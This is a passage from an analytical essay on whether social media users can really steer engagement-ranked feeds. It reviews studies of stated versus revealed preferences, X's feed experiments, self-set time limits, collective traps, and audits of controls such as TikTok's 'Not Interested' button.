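Twenty of the others, from a pool aged 18 to 24, took part in an interview. Each chose one of three invented users (an activist, a "free thinker" and a young conservative), named the values that should guide that user's feed, and built the feed from fifteen posts. Most put reliable sources near the top. On average, their feeds differed from a ranking by total engagement more than random orderings did.

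Participants chose for an invented user so that they would not have to say anything flattering or embarrassing about themselves. But this meant they were judging what would be good for someone else. One participant put Fox News and CNN side by side so that the imagined reader would not get just one kind of content. Someone can hold that considered view of what is good for a reader without ever wanting to read both themselves. This may also explain why Kim's participants produced feeds about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, while in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preference showed people less from the other party. Milli's participants were judging tweets for themselves.

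The study shows that most of its 20 participants could turn general values into a concrete order of posts. It cannot show how common the gap is, what these people wanted in their own feeds, or whether they would have read the feeds they built. It also cannot show how such feeds compare with a real platform's, because the study's engagement ranking was not personalized.

Four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, one of them reasoning that a company would want people to stay on the site. The other two sincerely and consistently wanted a trustworthy and educational feed, but they did not know which outlets were reliable, so they picked posts that grabbed attention.

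### Other ways of asking

Newer systems try to get better answers from users by changing how and when they ask. Pilot keeps a user's requests as a list of rules. Its fullest version labels the topics inside each post, so users can point to what they are reacting to. One participant saw a post labelled with both Elon Musk and podcasts and wanted more of one and less of the other, which a single button for the whole post could not have expressed. Users can also see how many posts a rule affects, pause it, or restore an earlier version of the list. This helps users who are guessing at what they want, because they can see a rule's effect and undo it. One participant was about to add more filters when they noticed that an existing one matched nothing.

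Stored rules are more likely to go out of date. Quick reactions leave behind rules that no longer match what the user wants and that someone has to clean up, which Goyal and colleagues call "preference debt." One participant expected to spoil the feed with hasty taps and return every couple of days to repair it. The sessions lasted little more than an hour, so this is a prediction of how the debt would build up rather than a measurement.

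Some preferences were hard to express as rules. Six of the ten participants in the second trial wanted more variety, more balance or an occasional unfamiliar item, and had no direct way to ask for it. One liked the idea of their instructions not applying to about a tenth of the feed.

Barua and colleagues argue that people often can't state their preferences on demand, because they work them out and change them as they use a service. Compass therefore collects preferences while they scroll. A user might start by asking for more "scientific fun facts". When it is unclear whether a video fits the request, Compass prompts the user and uses the answer to refine the description. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass offers to create a rule against video games. It also periodically summarizes what the person has been watching.

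Compass removes videos that match an "avoid" rule. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match a "see more" request, it searches for suitable videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube will recommend similar ones. It thus conveys the user's stated preference to YouTube's engagement-based ranking by faking the behavior that would reveal it. When this works too slowly, Compass inserts videos directly.

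In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version that left them to write and manage their requests on a separate page. Compass users revised their requests 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others. Videos matching their "see more" requests made up 49.3% of Compass users' feeds and 58.7% of their watch time, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% for the others. So people did watch what they had asked for, but many of the requests were for things like *Malcolm in the Middle* and the history of the Beatles, which take little willpower to watch.

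The better match does not show that reflection had improved the requests. Barua and colleagues attribute it largely to the background activity, which Compass ran nearly four times as often as the other version. The match in the Compass group was also good from the start and stayed level, though it should have risen over time if the requests were getting better. Users turned down fewer of the prompts as the trial went on, which the researchers take as a sign that the suggestions had become more accurate, but users may also have got used to accepting them. When people haven't formed preferences, a system that suggests some may end up shaping what they want.

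The prompts appear mid-session, when people have something definite to react to, which should help anyone who finds an empty settings page baffling. But in the model of a user in two minds, the impulsive part is most likely to be in charge at that point, and a pause between two short videos leaves little time for unhurried thought.

Pinterest uses surveys instead of user controls. It asks users what they find helpful, beautiful or inspiring, and trains the ranking models for its home feed, search results and related posts on the answers, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* Meta also trains a model for Facebook Reels on survey answers. Regular surveys can keep up with changing tastes, and users don't have to clean up a list of old rules. But Barua and colleagues consider in-feed surveys too sparse and general to capture what an individual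 wants.

Pinterest's engineers called surveys "an excellent avenue for de-biasing the system". Surveys can correct a bias towards whatever draws clicks, but the choice of question introduces another. Khambatta and colleagues got two different rankings by changing "actually" to "ideally". Similarly, a company that asks what is inspiring will probably learn something different from one that asks what is fun.

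### Whether an aspiration is a mistake

The argument against recommending what people say they aspire to is that a recommender has to pick something for a person to watch or read now, and aspirations are poor predictors of what that person will choose or enjoy. People offered their supposed ideal article chose it less often and enjoyed it less. Aspirations are also easy to state, because someone who asks for documentaries on Sunday doesn't have to sit through one until Thursday, after work. And they may come from other people. In the newspaper's account of the film experiment, people knew that *Schindler's List* was a great movie because all their friends said so. A service that took every such wish literally could fill people's evenings with things they feel they ought to like, and leave them feeling guilty for skipping them.

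On the other hand, people can ask for something without predicting that they will want it in the moment. They set an alarm for six because they expect not to want to get up then, and a clock that learned from the snooze button to ring later each day would defeat the purpose. If a request to a recommender works the same way, behaviour that departs from it is no evidence against it, because users make the request when they expect to act differently without it.

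Some people make real sacrifices to back up such instructions. Milkman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered former clients a savings account designed to hold them to their plans. Women were more likely to open one if their answers to hypothetical questions showed more present bias.

The alarm clock argument is persuasive when people make a request knowing that it will change their feed, and more so if they have seen the result and kept the setting. It is much weaker for survey answers, which people give without knowing what a company will do with them. Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' study never asked for articles that would improve them either; the models inferred that wish from their ratings. The researchers propose letting people ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, even if their clicks suggest otherwise.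 That would be an explicit instruction, but they did not test it. None of these studies let people try both kinds of feed for a while and then choose which to keep.

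## When users choose the engagement-driven feed anyway

X gives its users two feeds in separate tabs. "For you" is engagement-driven and the default, and "Following" is a chronological following feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that 76% of the active American users they surveyed in July 2023 were using "For you". This is a problem for the third premise of the control argument, that users who have a choice will choose in line with what they say they want.

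The objection is that users can easily leave the engagement-driven feed, so those who stay, or leave and come back, must want it, whatever they say in a survey. Like the case for ranking by clicks, this argument relies on revealed preference, but it is harder to dismiss. Someone who tries the other feed for a week and returns has compared the two, whereas a click may be a reflex.

Many of the people in that 76% may never have made a choice, since staying on a default doesn't require one. People also forget that they have options. In the trial of Compass, the YouTube Shorts extension, Barua and colleagues found that participants who had to manage their requests on a separate page were more likely to forget that the system existed. So the objection applies only to people who know about the alternative and have tried it.

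### Four explanations for going back

Suppose a woman switches to a following feed on Monday and is back on the engagement-driven one by Friday. She may have compared the two and liked the engagement-driven feed better, which is informed preference. She may have preferred the following feed but gone back late on Thursday, when she was tired and wanted something more gripping, which is temptation. The following feed may have been a worse alternative because it put her sister's posts below forty from a newspaper. Or she may be in a collective trap, where she would be glad to see the engagement-driven feed disappear but doesn't want to miss what all her friends are watching.

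The platform's log looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to see what she does under other conditions.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Informed preference | She keeps the feed after trying good alternatives, is content with it on reflection, and has no use for tools that restrict her |
| Temptation | She chooses differently for next week than for tonight, and will pay for a tool that holds her to the earlier choice |
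| Worse alternative | She leaves once someone offers her a better-built feed |
| Collective trap | She would need payment to leave alone, but would pay for everyone to leave together |

More than one explanation may be true of the same person.

### A chronological feed as the alternative

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of an alternative feed. Around the 2020 presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram to either a chronological feed or the usual ranking. People on the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and liked, commented and reshared less, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not change detectably.

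Study participants who were moved off engagement-ranked feeds spent some of the time they saved on other engagement-driven feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that their use of TikTok rose by 36%, or 2.19 hours over the whole study, and their use of YouTube by 20%, or 5.63 hours. This could mean that people like engagement ranking and will look for it elsewhere, or equally that they find it hard to resist, so the result can't distinguish informed preference from temptation.

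The chronological feed also had mixed effects. On Facebook it cut the share of uncivil content by almost half but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. People saw more political content on both platforms. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that a plain chronological feed is not a reasonable alternative, partly because the posts available to a Facebook user only make sense together if they are ranked. Without ranking, all the posts from a user's groups compete for space with friends' comments, and nothing limits how much of the feed is taken up by people who post all day.

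A plain list of recent posts is a weak rival to a good ranking built on what users say they want, which could keep the list's reduction in incivility and still demote untrustworthy sources. Someone who prefers engagement ranking to the plain list might still prefer this third option. Even against the plain list, engagement ranking had only a very small overall advantage in users' answers in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues.

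An assigned feed also differs from a chosen one. People who choose a following feed usually have a reason, and they can prune the accounts they follow until the feed suits them. Participants assigned one in an experiment see posts from whatever accounts they already follow. If they built that list while using an engagement-driven feed, they had little reason to avoid noisy accounts, because the ranking showed them only some of each account's posts. Guess and colleagues measured what happens to ordinary users who are assigned a chronological feed. They did not test which feed those users would pick after having time to adjust both.

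Some evidence suggests that people are more willing to switch feeds when the alternative is better built. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compares a baseline feed with feeds based on what users said they wanted. When researchers interviewed participants to draw out those wishes, participants preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time, but they still preferred the baseline 29% of the time and had no preference in the remaining 23%. When participants filled in a structured form by themselves, 33% preferred the resulting feed, 28% preferred the baseline, and 37% had no preference. The difference between the two groups was modest but statistically significant. The appeal of a feed built to users' wishes therefore depended on how well they had been helped to state them.

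Mastodon, a social network with chronological feeds, attracts people who have decided against engagement-driven ones. The users interviewed for *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) mostly preferred chronological order and disliked ranking that aims at engagement. But one missed having the most relevant posts pushed to the top, and another was happier with Bluesky's algorithm than with Twitter's. If a chronological feed doesn't fully satisfy even some people who sought one out, it is not surprising that others try it and return to the engagement-driven feed.

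### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran a second large experiment, this time without the platform's cooperation. They randomly assigned 4,965 X users to "For you" or "Following" for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Since 24% of them were already using the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effects of switching the engagement ranking on as well as off. They compared people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there. Effects are in standard deviations.

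| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative activists among followed accounts | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The effects in the first three rows of the "on" column are statistically significant at the 5% level, but none of the effects in the "off" column are.

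This asymmetry suggests that switching the ranking off does not undo its effects, but the experiment did not test that directly. The researchers switched some people to "For you" and others away from it, but switched nobody to it and then back. They infer that the effects persist because people followed more conservative activists while using "For you", and those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to "For you" than in those of people who had not.

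This mechanism is plausible, but people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also react differently to what they see. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they accept that traits such as a desire for control could explain part of it.

If the mechanism is right, it weakens the objection in two ways. First, engagement ranking helped pick the accounts a user follows, so trying the following feed doesn't show them what a feed without its influence would be like. Second, a user who is content after years on "For You" may be content partly because the feed has changed what they look for. They would still have a real preference for it, but that would be poor evidence that the feed matched what they originally wanted.

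The experiment also gives some support to the idea that users choose feeds out of informed preference. People who had chosen the chronological feed were more likely to use X for hard news (73%, against 68% of "For you" users). News organizations supplied about 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% of those in "For you", where entertainment accounts had a larger share. Some users seem to have picked the feed that matched what they came for, and some of the others presumably came to be entertained. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* makes a similar point about YouTube. Later studies showed that viewers often reached extreme political channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many researchers had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

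For many users, the choice between the two feeds may not matter very much. In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time. They were paid $2.50 for doing so and completing the survey, some were already using the feed they were assigned, and everyone in the sample had agreed to take part. Still, those who had to switch were only slightly more likely to drop out than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%), and their wellbeing did not change detectably.

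### Temptation and self-set limits

People who expect to give in to temptation sometimes restrict their own future choices, which people who simply prefer the feed have no reason to do. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for this behavior in *Digital Addiction*, a study of about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could use an app to set a daily time limit for each of these. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it immediately.

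Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% set limits low enough to restrict their use and kept using them to the end of the experiment. Over twelve weeks, access to the limit-setting tool cut their use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone with a settled, informed preference for their current amount of use has no reason to pay for a tool that limits it.

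Allcott and colleagues also tested whether use is habit-forming. For three weeks they paid another randomly selected group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and the group's use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. Habit makes temptation more harmful, because an extra half hour tonight also makes the app more tempting tomorrow. A model combining the two results predicts that people without self-control problems would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%.

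Participants varied widely around that average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked about their phone use in general, 42% wanted no change, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

People can give in to temptation and still be better off with the apps than without them. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year if it holds for all American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. By these figures, the typical user spends too much time on the apps but still benefits from them overall.

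The estimates have several weaknesses. Participants volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the first months of the pandemic, before short videos were as widespread as they are now. The surveys also guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal, and the researchers expect that offering the tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. The 31% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how habits build and fade, though most of the alternative assumptions they tested gave larger effects.

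The main gap in applying this experiment to the choice between feeds is that it limited time, not ranking. A person may want 40 minutes of the engagement-driven feed instead of 70 without wanting a different feed. The limits worked as the model of a user in two minds would predict, because people set them a day ahead and could not easily lift them mid-scroll. If temptation does draw people back from a following feed, the experiment suggests that a similar control on switching feeds would help. X's two tabs don't provide one, because the user can switch back with one tap.

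### Staying because others stay

The fourth explanation needs no weakness of will. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, define a product market trap as a situation in which people choose to use a product that they would prefer not to exist. They write *u*(1, *X*) for what a person gets from using the product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) for what the same person gets from staying off it. They set the value of a world where nobody uses it, *u*(0, 0), to zero. For a free product:

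value of using it, given that others do = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

value of its existing at all = *u*(1, *X*)

Someone is in a trap if the first is positive and the second is negative. That can happen only if *u*(0, *X*) is negative, meaning that other people's use makes staying away unpleasant. Economists usually assume that *u*(0, *X*) is zero, which implies that anyone who chooses the product must benefit from it.

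To measure the two values, the researchers asked American college students in 2023 how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The students had reason to answer honestly, because a computer would draw the actual offer, and anyone whose minimum was below it would be paid the full offer. They first answered assuming that everyone else would stay on the platform. A later question covered deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own, and students could either offer to pay for this or ask to be paid. The main samples contained 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

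| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

In the notation above, the average value of TikTok's existence to its users is −$24, and the value of using it while others do is $55. The average value of being off it while others are on must then be about −$79. The corresponding figure for Instagram is −$53. These students lose a little by being on TikTok, but would lose much more by being off it while others stayed on.

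Students might have been expressing a general dislike of phones or technology companies. To check, the researchers put the same questions to 272 users of map apps, who on average still wanted a substantial payment for everyone to give up the apps. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished did not exist. Some students named entertainment, information or addiction, so the trap and temptation overlap.

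The trap is probably less common than the sample suggests. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join a study about deactivating their accounts. Of the Instagram users who agreed, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with a still substantial 39% of those who refused. The mass deactivation was also uncertain because it required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up, but participants who thought it more likely valued the platforms even less.

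Bursztyn and colleagues studied whether people stay on a platform, and a trap that keeps someone on a platform doesn't necessarily keep them on a particular feed. An Instagram user can hide recommended posts and still see what friends post. TikTok relies on its ranking to show people videos by strangers, so leaving the engagement-driven feed there is closer to leaving the service. Where the trap does operate, an individual setting can't free anyone from it. A student who would pay $24 for everyone to stop, but would have to be paid $55 to stop alone, won't use an off switch even if it works.

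### Which explanation fits whom

When people try a chronological feed and go back, the explanation with the most direct evidence is that the alternative was worse. The feeds they tried showed more untrustworthy content or had no way to put relevant posts first. Participants were also more willing to leave a baseline feed when an interviewer had helped them specify a better one, but this result comes from comparing feeds in a study. The evidence would be stronger if people had used the better feed for some months and kept it.

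Temptation is the most likely explanation for heavy users who say they want to cut down, and it accounts for perhaps a third of the time Allcott's volunteers spent on these apps. The trap fits many of the students on TikTok and somewhat fewer of those on Instagram. Informed preference probably also explains the choices of a large group, made up of people who want no change in their habits and people who open X for entertainment and get it. The third premise holds for this group without any change of feed, because they already have what they would choose.

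The objection is therefore correct for some users but can't be generalized to all of them. Most of the evidence for it comes from people choosing between engagement ranking and a list of recent posts, and rejecting that list is not the same as rejecting control over the feed.

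## How to tell effective control from cosmetic control

Someone who rejects a list of recent posts may still want to control what the engagement ranking shows. That helps only if the system does what the user asks, which is the fourth premise of the control argument. Users can't easily check this because they see the posts they get, but not the ones they would have gotten if they had asked for nothing.

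The best-known evidence for this worry comes from Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) in *The Illusion of Control*. They built an experimental social feed with control settings and ran two studies on it, one with interviews and one online. Some of the controls worked and others acted at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls did anything, so the researchers called them placebos. When the feed didn't match what people had asked for, they often blamed themselves. (Privacy researchers have found that a similar feeling of control can lead people to disclose more.)

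People can also notice a real change and mistake its cause. In October 2026 some users of Meta's Threads noticed that their feeds had improved, with fewer posts from what looked like fake accounts and more from people they followed. Many credited a cyberattack that had knocked out servers at the Russian company Yandex, according to a Bengali report by bdnews24 (2026). Meta said it had changed the ranking to favour accounts that users follow.

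### Four tests

Since users' impressions are unreliable, a control needs other tests. An effective control passes four:

- *Scope.* The user can tell what the instruction covers, such as a single post, a topic or an author.
- *Effect.* The feed differs from what the same user would have seen without the instruction.
- *Duration.* The difference lasts as long as the user intended.
- *Precedence.* The instruction still holds when the user's later behaviour points the other way.

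A control that has too little effect, or whose effect doesn't last, is cosmetic if it still makes users feel they have chosen something. The company may not intend this, since a button that worked well when engineers added it can lose its effect as they change the rest of the system.

Precedence is the hardest test to pass. People who ask for fewer political quarrels often do so because they know they will watch one if it appears. If watching one cancels the request, the system returns to ranking by revealed preference, and the request has had only a temporary effect.

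### How a weighted instruction can lose

Suppose a system scores each post *p* by adding its predicted engagement, *E*, to a bonus for matching what the user asked for:

score(*p*) = *E*(*p*) + *w* × *M*(*p*)

*M* is 1 if the post matches the user's request and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the weight the platform gives to requests. Suppose a user asks for more gardening posts. A post about a political quarrel doesn't match the request and has a predicted engagement of 0.9, while an article on pruning matches it and has a predicted engagement of 0.6.

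| Situation | Quarrel | Pruning article | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.9 | 0.6 | Quarrel |
| Weight of 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Quarrel |
| Weight of 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Pruning article |
| Weight of 0.4, after more quarrels | 0.95 | 0.85 | Quarrel |

At a weight of 0.2, the quarrel is still at the top, and it will stay there unless the weight exceeds 0.3. The pruning article has moved up past every unrelated post that scores between 0.6 and 0.8, though, so the user will probably notice more gardening, and the company can truthfully say that it takes requests into account.

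The last row shows a failure of precedence. The user has watched a few more quarrels and scrolled past some gardening, so the model now predicts engagement of 0.95 for the quarrel and 0.45 for the pruning article. The instruction is still in place and its weight is still 0.4, which was enough before, but the weight would now have to exceed 0.5.

A filter avoids this problem because it removes posts before scoring, as X does with muted words, so high predicted engagement can't bring them back. But filters tend to do worse on scope. Meta's *User Control*, a list of the company's settings, illustrates hidden words with a vegetarian who blocks suggested posts containing "meat" or "steak". That user would also lose a post called "How I gave up meat".

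A platform that uses a weight also decides how large it is and when to change it. According to Mick, X changed the weight on predicted "not interested" taps four times between August and December 2026, making the penalty larger each time. X also raised the weight of a like over the same period, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. The penalty still rose relative to copying a link, which kept its weight of 20. The button looked the same to users throughout, and on platforms that don't publish their weights, nobody outside could have made these comparisons.

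### Topics and the engagement objective

Even a large weight on the user's request may leave the engagement objective unchanged. Suppose two gardening posts compete for a place in a feed. A calm guide to pruning has a predicted engagement of 0.5, and a furious video about a neighbour who poisoned a hedge has 0.8. Both match the request, so both get the same bonus. They score 0.9 and 1.2 with a weight of 0.4, and 4.5 and 4.8 with a weight of 4, so the video leads by 0.3 whatever the weight.

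When a user chooses a subject, the system still selects posts within it by predicted engagement. This may be enough for a user who wanted less politics, but a user who wanted less anger or clickbait may get the same kind of posts about the new subject.

Meta says it orders posts in its feeds by combining several predictions: how likely the user is to comment on a post, how likely the user's friends are to comment if the user shares it, whether it will start a discussion, and whether the user would call it "worth your time" in a survey. Choosing topics does not let the user decide how much predicted comments count compared with predicted survey answers.

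Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, calls topics "only the start" in an essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, and says Instagram is working on letting users request particular people, moods and types of content. A request for a calmer mood would separate the two gardening posts, if the system can recognize calm. It would address the user's complaint more closely than any list of subjects, though the platform would still decide how much weight to give it.

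Instagram's topic control did not accept requests for more posts from accounts the user follows, as Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Users can get those posts by switching to a separate chronological feed. On Threads, Meta moved followed accounts up in the main ranking for everyone, without users changing a setting.

### Controls on Instagram, Facebook, Threads and TikTok

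In December 2025, Meta gave all American users of Reels, Instagram's short videos, a control called Your Algorithm, and in June 2026 it extended the control to the main feed. Your Algorithm shows people the topics that the system infers they care about and lets them add or remove some. The list starts from the user's past engagement, as Hutchinson explains in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026), so the user begins by correcting what the system inferred from their behaviour.

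That is useful in itself, because people can seldom see what a recommender has inferred about them. But a topic's label doesn't show exactly what the topic covers. Mosseri explains that ranking models place content on a kind of map, with similar items close together, and that language models can now describe a cluster of items in ordinary words. In his example, a photo of an outfit worn by the actor Colman Domingo lies near a menswear video by Domingo's stylist and near the topic "men's fashion". Someone who removes "men's fashion" can't tell from the label whether photos of Domingo will go too. According to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*, the panel does show sample videos for each topic, which give users some idea of what it includes.

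Meta launched a version of Your Algorithm on Facebook in October 2026 that also accepts requests in the user's own words. Users who tap "interested" or "not interested" may be asked why. Meta said that recommendations would respond "in real time, adapting within the same session", as Sunil (2026) reports in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*. If so, the control has a quick effect on recommendations.

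These instructions may not take precedence over other signals. Meta says it combines them with existing signals, according to Trattner (2026) in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*. Those signals include what people watch and engage with, and Meta gave no public formula for the weights, as the marketing-software company Postoria notes in *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026). In terms of the example above, people outside Meta know that *w* is greater than zero, but not whether it is nearer to 0.2 or 0.4. A system that adapts to users' instructions within a session may also adapt to their subsequent behavior in that session.

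Threads is the clearest about how long a user's request lasts. In February 2026 it introduced Dear Algo, which lets users request changes to their feed in a public post, such as "Dear algo, show me more posts about podcasts". The change lasts three days, and other users can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). A private version, Your Algo, followed in June and lets users choose one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026).

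Threads also labels posts that appear because of a request. Connor Hayes, who runs Threads, described this in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. He added that Threads turns down some requests, mostly because the app doesn't allow or recommend that kind of content or doesn't have enough of it. The labels let users check part of the effect, which is rare. They only help with requests to see more of something, since a user who asks for less can't see which posts are missing.

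The short periods suit Meta's examples, a live basketball game and a television series that the user hasn't caught up on. They also stop old requests from piling up, which Pilot's researchers feared would happen. But someone who wants less gambling content for good would have to ask again every week. The control doesn't last long enough for that person, though it isn't deceptive, because the user picks the period from a list. Meta's chronological feeds in Europe were worse because the setting reverted without warning when users left the feeds and came back.

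TikTok's Manage Topics gives users a slider for each of several broad subjects, including sport, travel, humour and current affairs. A note beside each slider lists what the subject includes, such as painting, drawing, graphic design and art tutorials for "creative arts". TikTok says that these settings do not eliminate a subject entirely, so by its own account even the lowest position only reduces it. Its keyword filters are stricter and also cover related words, so a filter on "remodeling" applies to "renovation" too.

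Companies' wording often indicates which kind of control they are offering. In its list of controls, Meta promises a result for two of them: hidden words "hide" posts, and snoozing suggested posts stops them for 30 days. It says only that tapping "not interested" "informs our recommendation systems", which means Meta will count the tap as evidence but doesn't promise a particular result.

### An audit of TikTok's "Not Interested" button

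Companies' descriptions of a control can't show whether it works. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested one control directly, using automated accounts on simulated Android phones. They chose cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics.

For each topic, an account searched for videos and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in TikTok's main feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. The researchers next created four new accounts and sent TikTok data that gave each of them the same viewing history in the feed. For the next 200 videos, two of these copies skipped everything, while the other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". For a final 200 videos, one account from each pair went back to watching videos on the topic without marking them "Not Interested",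 while the other continued as before.

Ordinary users can't see what they would have been recommended if they had acted differently. Copying an account makes that comparison possible. Because the copies had the same history, any large difference that later appeared between their recommendations must have come from how each was used after the copying.

In a preliminary trial on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of what TikTok showed to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts with no known interests. In the main experiment, the "Not Interested" button worked better than skipping in ten of fifteen runs and about as well in the other five. The fast scrolling that some of Vaccaro's participants resorted to therefore does have an effect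 on TikTok, but usually a weaker one than the button.

The accounts watched each unwanted video before marking it, so TikTok's system received two opposite signals about the same video. On balance, the marking outweighed the viewing. This is good evidence that marking a video has an effect and that it takes a limited kind of precedence over watching.

The final stage tested what happened after the complaints stopped. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the account that resumed watching the topic got significantly more of it than its twin.

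| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share for an account that skipped everything | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button's effect lasted in ten of fifteen runs, compared with four for skipping. In the other five button runs, new viewing overrode the earlier taps. This suggests that TikTok treats a tap as strong evidence of the user's current interests rather than as a standing instruction. Where the effect lasted, it may have been partly because the button left the account few videos on the topic to watch, which users would also consider a success.

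A relapse isn't necessarily a fault, because the account had gone back to watching cooking videos, and a person who did that might have changed their mind. TikTok's system can't distinguish that person from one who has lapsed, because the button doesn't let users indicate which applies to them.

The figures may not carry over to real users, who have many interests and can replace an unwanted topic with a new one. Few people would watch 200 videos and mark every one on the unwanted topic. TikTok also makes the button hard to find, since users have to long-press a video or open the "Share" menu. The audit had only five runs per topic and did not cover the topic sliders.

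Many users say that the button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues think both they and the audit may be right, because a large reduction can still fall short of what people expect. If 4.75% of videos are about cooking, someone who scrolls through 200 will see nine or ten of them. Even an account that had never shown interest in sports betting got three betting videos in 200. That is too few to bother most people, but someone trying to give up gambling may have wanted none.

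### An instruction as one signal among several

One reason platforms don't simply follow users' instructions is that users give few of them, just as they answer few surveys. So when Facebook introduced its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, Meta (2022) trained a model to predict people's preferences from the few taps it had, and added it to a system that already used thousands of signals.

People's interests also change faster than their settings. Meta (2025) says it tailors feeds to activity so that the feeds change with people's interests, and that many people expect this.

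Mosseri adds that recommendations show people things they would not have thought to ask for and help unknown creators find an audience. He concedes that choosing whom to follow, which used to shape what people saw, "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over the main feed. He thinks giving people more say is good for Instagram's business.

Requests are often vague. "Less stressful news" could refer to a subject, a tone or the time of day, and a system that took it literally might hide a flood warning. The user's behaviour can help a system work out what they meant.

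These are good reasons for a system to use behaviour when it interprets a request, and to keep learning about matters the request doesn't cover. They don't justify dropping a clear request because of a few clicks. The argument from changing interests is weakest here, since users who change their minds about an exclusion can lift it if the setting is easy to find. Calling an instruction "one signal among several" also leaves its weight unspecified, since the phrase fits a weight of 0.2 as well as one of 0.4.

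### Trattner's proposals on scope and duration

Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommenders, proposes a similar division. His example is a person who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and the person moves on, but the feed keeps showing articles about the illness. A general reset would erase too much, because the person wants to correct only one inference and have it stay corrected.

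Trattner therefore wants platforms to distinguish between three requests: showing a topic less often, pausing it for a month, and excluding it until further notice. A pause or exclusion should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, and reading one related article should not end it. "Show less" may keep adapting to behaviour if the platform makes that clear. In the weighted example, "show less" would remain a term in the score, while a pause or exclusion would act as a filter.

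He proposes that users should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others or the accounts they follow. Someone who pauses recommended disaster videos should still be able to find a newspaper's coverage of a disaster through search. Since topics overlap and systems misclassify posts, the platform should show how it has interpreted a request and let the user correct it. It should also tell the user what will replace the paused recommendations, such as posts from followed accounts, posts on chosen topics or popular posts.

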